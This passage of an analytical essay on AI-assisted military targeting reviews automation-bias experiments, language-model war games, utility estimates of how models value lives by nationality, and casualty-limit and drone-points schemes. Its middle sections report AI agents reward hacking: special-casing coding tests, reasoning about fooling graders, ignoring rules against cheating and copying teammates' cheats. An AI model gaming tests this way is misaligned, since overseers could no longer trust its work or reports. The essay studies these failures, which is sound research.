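This is encouraging, though workers still investigated more than half of the families the software had wrongly marked as mandatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working conditions to see which helped, but they suggest several. Workers heard the call itself, which the software did not use. They could open the county's records, which still held the correct history, and they had time to read them. They had also learned to judge cases before the score existed, and staff who started later might not do as well.

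A target reviewer may have none of these advantages. The Israeli officers described reviews that took about 20 seconds, with little more than a voice recording to check. Someone who joins a targeting cell after the software arrives may never have built a target list without it. A Maven user who has time to look at drone footage and population data on the same screen might be closer to the call workers' situation.

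The hotline's workers also handled every call, and they investigated around 30% of those with the lowest scores. In targeting, a reviewer may never see a strike option near the bottom of a long list. The West Point experiment could not test for this omission, because it measured only whether people accepted wrong advice they had seen.

### Correct predictions of the wrong quantity

In all of these studies, the advice could be wrong about a question with a right answer. The questions were whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile, and whether the hotline's score matched the one the model would have produced from correct data. A ranking system can pass every check of this kind even if its objective was badly chosen.

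In the earlier example of the drone and the jet, the software ranks the drone first because it is closer. A careful reviewer checks the position, speed and fuel of both aircraft and confirms that every figure is correct and the drone will arrive first. The drone will also kill three more civilians than the jet, but the software's output includes nothing about civilian deaths, so the reviewer finds no mistake. A cadet with a perfect score in the West Point experiment could approve the drone while paying full attention.

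Feedback might even increase people's trust in a ranker that targets the wrong quantity. A dispatcher whose software minimizes average response time will see that average improve, and a hospital that compares its patients' predicted costs with their bills will find that they match. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If the same holds for rankers, people could trust one that predicts the wrong quantity very well more than one that predicts the right quantity fairly well.

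De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that when a system's objective leaves out some of a decision's drawbacks, a person can trust the system without following its recommendation. A call worker may believe that a family is likely to be reported again and still decide not to investigate, because the caller is a neighbour with a grudge. To make that judgement, the worker must have heard the call and must know that the score predicts further reports, not danger to the child.

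The hospital study is a better guide here than the hotline study, because the hospital's ranker was trained on the wrong label but had no technical fault. Most of the racial gap remained after doctors reviewed the referrals, so adding an expert reviewer does not reliably correct a poor objective.

### Advice about whose lives to save

A few experiments have tested advice about values directly. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an assistant on command exercises for three months. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose between five ways of ending an imaginary war. The options ranged from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians living, with about 6 million deaths, to the reverse, with about 4 million.

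After each cadet had chosen, the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. It gave no new facts, but 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The share who changed was 49% among cadets advised by the robot and 48% among those advised by the human, although one cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimize civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. By the end, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and one was less so.

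This suggests that a recommendation can change how officers weigh lives even when it contains no factual claim they could check. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was small, every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their answer simply because the researchers asked again. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found a different pattern across nine moral dilemmas. AI advice based on moral duties made people more likely to choose the dutiful option, but advice to bring about the best overall outcome had little effect.

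*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) comes closer to a targeting system. Cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an "aggressive" AI and with a "conservative" one. The AI influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either version. If real operators respond the same way, a developer could change how many attacks they carry out by making the system slightly more aggressive, even if their orders stay the same.

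Tossell's cadets knew what the assistant's advice was meant to achieve and saw a death toll for every option. Users of a ranker may lack this information. Some cadets refused on principle, including one who wrote, "Civilians still should not die in military engagement." If the assistant had only ranked the five options, without giving the deaths or the reason, the cadets would have had less to object to, but the study did not test that version.

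### Telling users more about the advice

An obvious remedy is to tell users what a score optimises or to show them its weights. Some organisations publish this information, but experiments on whether it changes users' choices are hard to find. Recent studies mostly test other kinds of explanation, with modest results.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) split an AI's overall advice into separate recommendations, one for each type of data. This is a little like showing the parts of a score without their weights. With only the overall advice, participants were right to follow or reject it 61.8% of the time. When they also saw the separate recommendations and an explanation, this rose to 66.9%. The gain came from following the AI more often, and participants became no better at telling good advice from bad. About two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct, so following more of it helped.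 The same display would presumably also have led people to follow an AI with the wrong objective more often.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users relied on the AI more appropriately when they could see its confidence level, while detailed explanations did little to change their reliance. A confidence level helps users with doubtful predictions, but it would not help in the drone case, because the prediction that the drone will arrive first can be certain.

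*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) addresses values more directly. Participants chose which AI adviser to ask from a set that matched their decision, their reasoning or both. They picked the adviser that matched their reasoning 40% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than the one that matched only their decision. People apparently care about an adviser's reasons when they can see them. But choosing an adviser with similar reasoning is different from rejecting a recommendation because its reasons are bad, and officers can rarely choose between targeting systems.

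A more direct experiment could use the drone and the jet. Every reviewer would see correct figures for time and fuel, with the drone ranked first. One group would see only this, a second would also be told that the ranking ignored civilian deaths, and a third would see the expected deaths for both aircraft. If the warning alone led more people to choose the jet or ask about casualties, disclosing the ranking's objective would be useful in itself. If only the death figures made a difference, armed forces would have to estimate the harm from every option before anyone chose.

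Evidence on time pressure is also incomplete. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both a shorter time limit and more of each aircraft hidden, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Following the advice may also be reasonable when a key feature is completely hidden. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. None of this research shows whether hurried reviewers are less likely to question an objective, though they would have less time to look for options lower on the list.

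### From the laboratory to operations

The percentages from these experiments are a poor guide to how often officers approve bad targets. In the aircraft, memory and war-dilemma tasks, participants had to give their own answer before they received advice. A target reviewer usually sees the recommendation first and may never form an independent view. This could make real reviewers more dependent on the software than the participants were.

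Other differences could work in either direction. The aircraft adviser was wrong half the time. A useful military system should be wrong much less often, so its users would have fewer mistakes to catch but might also stop looking for them. Real officers could be more careful because they know that people may die, or less careful after using the same system for months. Cadets in their early twenties may also behave differently from a major who has worked on targeting for fifteen years.

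Participants in the experiments were also free to reject the advice, and nobody pressed them to work faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that standard procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even if no individual has an automation bias. The Israeli officers described something similar, since their instructions no longer required a thorough check. The paper proposes studying this with teams in a laboratory. Such a study could give reviewers a quota and a superior who wants it met, then measure how many still look further down the list.

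## Experiments on what AI models optimise and trade off

A researcher can give an AI model the same decision a thousand times and change one detail each time, which nobody can do with a commander. Researchers use some of these experiments to test whether a model exploits gaps in its objective, and others to work out what it will give up to get something else when nobody has specified the tradeoff. Researchers outside the armed forces can't run these tests on real targeting software, so they use games, programming problems and publicly available models.

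### Loopholes in games and code

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case of specification gaming. Researchers trained an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and didn't finish the course, yet the agent scored 20% more than human players on average. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought it raced very well, though the problem was obvious to anyone who watched the boat.

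Newer AI agents find loopholes in programming tests. An agent can write code that recognises each automatic test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, also reports that agents sometimes reason explicitly about fooling the grader and sometimes cheat despite instructions not to.

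METR (2026), an organisation that tests new models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. This cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR was estimating the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports an estimate of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and roughly ten times as long if it counted as success.

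The rate of reward hacking also depends heavily on the test. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol in one comparison. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a different set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13%. Some tasks offer more loopholes than others. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that more models tended to cheat on harder tasks, perhaps because honest solutions to them are harder to find.

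*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57% of runs, averaged over seven agents. Adding a rule against cheating to the instructions lowered the average only from 60% to 54%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, but DeepSeek's rose from 51% to 59%, which could be chance.

The rising trend reported in *Maintaining Benchmarks* reversed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the two companies' newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Reward hacking can therefore change from one capable model to the next, so a force that tested last year's model would also have to test this year's.

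### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams, with about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, committing to their design and predictions in advance. About four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the rest ran on five other commercial models.

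Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents had instructions not to try to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. A third of them cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence. The sentence only described how the check worked. It did not permit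 cheating, and the rule against cheating was still in place.

Of the agents that found an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents copied the cheat less often when the record labelled it rejected, but most still copied it. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the rate is well above the 7% for agents working alone but about the same as the first-round rate in teams with an empty record. If the reviewer's teams had also read the sentence about acceptance, seeing the rejected cheats may have added little to the cheating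 rate.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because it suggests that the system permits cheating, because it shows them code that passes when all their honest attempts have failed, or both. Rejecting the cheat removes the suggestion that cheating is permitted, but agents can still see the method.

Warnings worked best when they came early. When the record showed one cheater and had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A teammate's warning about the faulty test cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But after the record showed a cheat labelled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

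Agents did not always keep cheating on later problems. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

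One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to whether it will copy cheats. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

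### From cheating agents to target rankers

A ranker that applies a fixed formula to a fixed list does not search for loopholes, so the 68% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol cannot be used to estimate how often such a ranker would put the wrong person first.

The people who tune the ranker do search, however. They repeatedly try different features, labels and weights, and keep whichever version does best on a test. Suppose a team builds ten versions, each correct for 80% of the names it flags, and checks each version on a different sample of 100 names. Chance alone will make the scores vary by a few points, and the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. Reporting that figure would overstate the ranker's accuracy by about six points, even if nobody cheated. Testing the chosen version on names that weren't used to select it would remove this error.

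A fresh sample would not help if the test has a loophole. For example, the team might count a name as correct whenever an analyst approves it, and busy analysts might approve people with thick files more readily. Versions of the formula that favour thick files would then score best, whether or not those people are fighters. The formula stays fixed while it is in use, but over several rounds of tuning the organisation would have exploited the loophole, as the boat did.

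Vaid's results may also apply to such teams. The prediction that approval would spread cheating came from research on people, who break rules more often when they see others break them and win approval. An analyst who sees headquarters accept target files without a second source may stop looking for one. This worry is reasonable, though the experiments tested only software.

The results apply more directly if armed forces let AI agents write target files and read one another's work. Maven's users can already build assistants on language models. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents can't write code to fit the tests. In targeting, the closest equivalent would be a check against facts that the agent did not supply, such as a later investigation of who lived in a house. An analyst's approval would not be enough, because an agent could learn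 what analysts approve.

### Language models in simulated command

A model can also make troubling choices without exploiting any loophole. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models choose targets when nobody has told them how much weight to give civilian lives. The study used three general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, none of which is now among the leading models.

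Each simulation was an air war between six unnamed countries, all run by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30. Half of these were diplomacy, cyber operations and other steps short of a strike. The rest were strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

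To compare the harm, he assigned each civilian and dual-use target an expected civilian death toll, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a hospital as 210 and a residential city as 221.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
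| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Assigned deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Assigned deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 struck civilian targets in a larger share of simulations than either of the other models. The only statistically significant difference in the number of such strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini 2.5. The models did not differ significantly in how often they struck dual-use targets.

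In each simulation, six countries chose three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 choices. Civilian strikes were about 1.4% of LLaMA-3.1's choices and 0.4% of Gemini 2.5's. Choosing at random from the list would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per simulation. The models clearly avoided civilian targets, but even a rare proposal to bomb a refugee camp is a serious fault in a military adviser.

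Region made little difference overall. Drinkall found no regional effect on civilian strikes, but two models struck more dual-use targets in some regions. Gemini 2.5 struck 1.8 times as many in the Middle East and 1.6 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. LLaMA-3.1 struck 1.5 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. The study ran only ten simulations per region for each model, so it could have missed smaller effects. It also did not name the countries, which may have hidden any bias towards particular nations.

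The casualty figures are averages per strike, so extra strikes on minor targets can lower them. A model that hits only one hospital averages 210 deaths per strike. If it also hits 20 bridges, total deaths rise to 310 but the average falls to about 15. The measure also leaves out civilians killed in strikes on military targets, which amounts to giving their deaths a weight of zero.

The rise in later turns is also hard to interpret. One model ran all six countries, so an early strike by one could provoke the others. A model that advised one side against human opponents might behave differently. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison, so the results don't show whether officers would have chosen better targets from the same list.

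He concludes more broadly that a force that picks one language model over another is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. This seems sound for the models he tested. Buyers may not realise they are making this choice if they compare only price, speed and accuracy. The same could happen when users of Maven choose which company's model runs an application.

### Prices of lives in forced choices

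Drinkall's models chose among targets. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare outcomes directly, then calculated the tradeoff rates implied by their answers. An investigator could similarly estimate a penalty per death from the order in which a system ranks three strike options.

Each question described two states of the world, and the model had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose. The fit allows for inconsistent answers by treating each utility as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

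P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Mazeika and colleagues compared how a model values lives in two countries by finding the ratio between the numbers of lives that have equal utility. GPT-4o assigned about the same utility to ten American lives as to one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese ones below Pakistani ones. In a comparison by religion, about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life. They add that direct questions may produce answers denying any such preference.

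A model that trades ten lives in one country for one in another may have only a weak preference between the countries. If two countries have the same slope a, the ratio is e raised to the power of (difference in b) ÷ a. A difference of 2.3 with a slope of 1 gives a ratio of about 10, and so does a difference of only 0.23 with a slope of 0.1. In the second case, nationality has little effect on the model's choices, but the number of lives has little effect too, so it takes many more lives to make up for a small difference between countries. Such insensitivity to the number of lives would be a serious flaw in a system that weighs casualties, but a different flaw from a strong national preference.

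The question's wording is another source of doubt, because it asks which of two "observations about the state of the world" the model would prefer. A model could prefer news that ten people in a poor country have been saved without valuing those ten people more, since the news might suggest that medical care there is improving, which would be good for many others.

### The dispute over stability

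Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on wording. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, changed the labels "A" and "B", rephrased the request and placed it within pages of computer code. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same. In all these checks, however, the model had to pick one of two options.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle answer for every pair of countries, so all 11 received identical scores.

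Khan and colleagues found the same kind of sensitivity when they gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between the populations of different countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters written in different cultural styles, and some preferences changed when the researchers asked for reasons first. Khan and colleagues conclude that these preferences largely result from how researchers ask for them.

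The two sets of results are compatible. GPT-4o appears to have a fairly steady order of countries that it uses when it must choose, but it doesn't apply that order when it may call the lives equal. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates between lives, so they did not directly test the ten-to-one figure. They did show that it would be misleading to quote the figure as GPT-4o's true valuation of a life.

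For a ranking system, though, the forced choice may be the more relevant test, because a ranked list has no "No preference" option unless the designers add one. If two strikes are alike except for whose civilians are at risk, one must still rank above the other, and a slight leaning could decide the order every time. Designers could prevent this by letting the system report ties, or by hiding the nationality of the people at risk from it.

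Later work has found similar rankings in newer models. Arctotherium's blog post *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* applied much the same method to a range of models and again found unequal valuations. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They fitted utilities to some of each model's choices about lives in different countries and could then predict its other choices about 93% of the time.

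Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences motivate the models. They asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. AI judges preferred texts written for an outcome the model had ranked highly over texts written for a low-ranked one only 51% of the time, which was no better than chance. Urging the model to try hard produced the better text 77% of the time, so the models could have written better texts.

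This counts against the fear that models secretly work harder for the countries they favour. It is less reassuring about a system that ranks targets, because its output is itself a choice between options. A preference can change the ranking without affecting the model's other behaviour.

The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Utility Engineering* researchers work, has since published a successor, the *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*. It includes newer models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but its questions cover which country they trust more or would rather see gain influence, not how much they value lives. It also drops refusals, so a model that refused most comparisons would get a ranking based on the few it answered. *Mind the Gap* (2026) handles this better by letting models answer "equal" or "depends", leaving those answers out of the ranking, and reporting separately how common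 they are.

### Simulated choices and fielded systems

Unlike in these experiments, a fielded targeting system that works properly would not offer hospitals or refugee camps as options, because they should be on a no-strike list. Such a filter would have stopped most or all of the civilian strikes in Drinkall's simulations, but not the roughly 15 to 17 strikes per simulation on dual-use targets, some of which may be lawful. Deciding which of those to strike first, and how much civilian harm to accept, is the kind of choice a ranker makes.

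The instructions will differ too. A commander's guidance might tell the model to minimise civilian deaths, and developers might train it further on military material. Drinkall thinks biases in the public models could plausibly survive such training because they are hard to remove, but he did not test this. The guidance might also have less effect than the wording of the facts. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models high-stakes decisions and found that describing the same odds as gains or as losses shifted the advice of all seven. An officer who types "a 90% chance that no civilians die" might therefore get different advice from one who types "a 10% chance that civilians die".

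Claude's role in ranking Maven's targets is disputed, and the language model may not do the ranking. If separate software scores the targets, testing the language model would not reveal the value tradeoffs in the ranking.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty described its later actions substantially better than the preferences it stated. Asking a model about its values would therefore be an easy but weak check. Armed forces would learn more by observing the decisions it makes with the prompts, data and checks that officers use.

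They could do this with strike options like those in the earlier example. Option B has a military value of 70 and one expected death. Option A has a value of 90, and the tester raises its expected deaths one at a time until the system ranks B first. If A is still first at five deaths but B is first at six, the system counts each death as a loss of between 4 and 5 points of military value. The tester can then reorder the facts, describe the odds differently, move the strike to another country or swap the language model. If the figure stays between 4 and 5, commanders can decide whether they accept it. If it ranges from 1 to 20, there is no single figure for them to judge, and the order of the list depends partly on how someone worded the request.

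## Systems that publish their weights or limits

If a tradeoff is written down, outsiders don't have to infer it from a ranking. Until 2018, the US military set numerical limits on the civilian deaths a commander could accept in a strike. Ukraine gives its drone units a fixed number of points for each kind of target. American transplant officials publish the formula that ranks patients for donated lungs. A Pentagon research programme explores letting users choose the values behind medical advice.

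### US limits on civilian deaths

According to Peter Gersten, the Air Force officer who headed the drone operations cell, the US limits began as a way to settle disputes with lawyers, not to protect civilians. They grew out of a dispute on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when an armed CIA drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house in Kandahar. Gersten was sure that the four people with Omar were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida replied that nobody could prove it, and Omar drove away. Gersten told Defense Daily that Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on numbers in advance, so that a general with a limit of six could strike a target with four bystanders without another argument.

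A commander who expected a strike to exceed the limit had to ask someone more senior, in some cases the president. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reports that the president and the defense secretary approved the limits, which the government normally classified.

Gersten, who later became a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, has given some of the clearest public figures. He put the limit at 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Limits also differed between wars. BuzzFeed News reports a general limit of 30 just after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and one as low as 1 in Afghanistan, where officials feared a backlash. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) attributed the regional differences to politics. The limits therefore reflected how much the deaths would harm the United States, as well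 as the target's value.

When Gersten needed a higher limit, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilians. He said Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". Perhaps Gersten asked only when he had a strong case, or perhaps the approval had become a formality, but he still had to tell another officer how many civilian deaths he was prepared to risk. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defends the limits because, she argues, nothing else forces commanders to discuss how many deaths are acceptable.

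Critics object that people come to treat a limit on civilian deaths as an allowance. A US intelligence official told BuzzFeed News that a soldier in a special operations drone programme had explained how his team decided whether too many civilians were present: "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." If he meant this literally, nine deaths needed no more justification than one. Graham (2018) rejects the charge that the limits are a war crime, but argues that commanders must not treat them as settling, even presumptively, whether to attack.

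A low limit may still save lives. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that civilian harm falls when the limit is lowered. The best test concerns a related rule, under which the Obama administration required "near certainty" that a drone strike outside declared war zones would kill no civilians. *Double Standards* (2021) found that civilian deaths from US strikes in Pakistan fell sharply under this rule. Earlier analysts had drawn opposite conclusions about its effect from the same casualty counts. David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air war against Iraq, thinks a limit of zero backfires because it prolongs a war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Those deaths fall outside a limit on each strike, and nobody has shown how many there were.

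A limit's usefulness also depends on the accuracy of the estimate that planners compare with it. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, said his team estimated Iraq's population from old census figures. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had placed there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, so he might have approved it even under a limit of zero.

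The Pentagon dropped the limits from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman said it had not found them "effective or useful", but also said it was generally impractical to measure how well a particular tool estimated civilian harm. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, strongly disagreed. He pointed to differences between predicted and actual harm, and said the military needed such figures to correct its tools.

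After 2018 the Pentagon relied more on procedures and specialist staff, and in 2022 it adopted a plan to expand both. On 30 January 2025 President Trump rescinded his predecessor's rules for strikes on terrorist targets and restored those from his own first term, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration also broadened the categories of target and let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force.

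Most of the specialists then lost their posts. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders about abolishing the civilian protection programme, and all of them opposed abolishing it. The staff still fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. Central Command had 16 specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had only one when the war with Iran began. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring 70 full-time posts.

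### Points for Ukrainian drone units

Ukraine's scheme assigns a value to the target instead of to bystanders. A unit that kills or gravely wounds a Russian soldier, or destroys equipment, submits at least two videos as proof and receives points. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that a government agency called Brave1 devised the scheme. The full list of point values is classified, but officials have announced many of them. The table uses values that DroneXL (2025) reported in November 2025.

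| Result | Points | Approximate value in equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Infantryman killed | 12 | $1,400 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | $2,900 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | $4,600 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | up to $5,700 |
| Soldier captured with a drone | 120 | $13,800 |

The dollar values come from a later report, Укрінформ's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026), which put the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 each. Units spend their points in an online government market that offers more than 800 products, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. They can buy drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) counted orders worth 14 billion hryvnias from the start of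 2026 to its spring update.

Anyone who knows the values can work out the tradeoffs. Capturing one soldier earns as many points as killing ten, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own. The value of killing an infantryman rose from 2 points to 6 and then to 12, so killing four now earns 48, more than the 40 for a tank. At 6 points each, four earned 24, so the last increase reversed the order of these two targets if a tank was already worth 40.

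Officials have changed the values often. They have added snipers and mobile air-defence crews, and also reward reconnaissance, supply and evacuation missions. On 4 December, Бондаренко (2026) reported in *В пять раз больше мотивации* that small air-defence units would get five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered drone as for an ordinary Shahed, the propeller-driven attack drone that Russia uses in large numbers.

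Mykhailo Fedorov, who has promoted the scheme and is now defence minister, believes these changes work. He said that raising the points for an infantryman from 2 to 6 doubled the number killed in a month, Euromaidan Press' *Politico* reports. The Independent linked the later rise from 6 to 12 points with 18,000 Russians killed or wounded in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. But the Inquirer dates that points rise to the autumn, and Fedorov's later remarks put it at around October, so it may have come too late to explain September's casualties. By March 2026 the monthly figure was 35,300 killed or seriously wounded, and Fedorov again credited the points, according to The Kyiv Independent (2026).

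Drone units very probably did attack more infantry, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the points. The head of Brave1, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told the Inquirer that Russia had moved its vehicles back from the front and was sending forward small groups of soldiers instead. Drone pilots would then have found more infantry and fewer tanks, however many points each was worth. Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in. And because units exchange points for drones, a higher reward lets them make more attacks even if pilots choose targets exactly as before.

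The new values applied to every unit at once, so there is no comparison group like the hamlets on either side of a rounding point. But the government has the videos. Researchers could use them to find moments when a pilot had both a vehicle and soldiers in view, and check whether pilots chose the soldiers more often after the change.

The scheme openly rewards destruction, which is only a proxy for winning the war. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Inquirer that killing infantry would not be enough to win, and that Ukraine also needed to strike further behind the front. None of the announced values deducts points for harm to civilians. Ukrainian forces have other rules about civilian harm, but under these values a pilot earns as much for hitting a lawful target beside an occupied farmhouse as for hitting the same kind of target in an empty field.

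### The American lung score

When a donated lung becomes available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could receive it. The older score combined how long patients would probably live with and without a transplant, but fixed boundaries also affected who came first. In December 2021, a board paper from the OPTN (2021), the network that sets US transplant rules, proposed replacing the boundaries with a single score for each patient. The change took effect on 9 March 2023.

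Before choosing the weights, the designers ran an exercise in the summer of 2020 in which members of the transplant community compared the system's goals in pairs. Analysts also worked backwards from the existing policy to find weights that would roughly reproduce its ranking, as an investigator might do with a list of strikes. The committee could then see what tradeoffs it was already making before it decided whether to keep them. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller), a draft with a chapter on the weights, then went out for public comment.

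Valapour reports that several rounds of this analysis led to a score with 15% of its weight on "candidate biology", which covers traits such as blood type that make a match harder to find, and 20% on "patient access", which helps groups such as children. The rest depends mainly on expected survival with and without a transplant and on how far the lungs must travel. The committee asked for more analysis before settling the whole formula.

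The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) describes a public website where anyone could change a weight, see the new order of patients and compare two candidates. This is much more useful than a percentage in a policy document. A similar tool in the UK could have shown a 30-year-old how the liver score ranked him against a 65-year-old.

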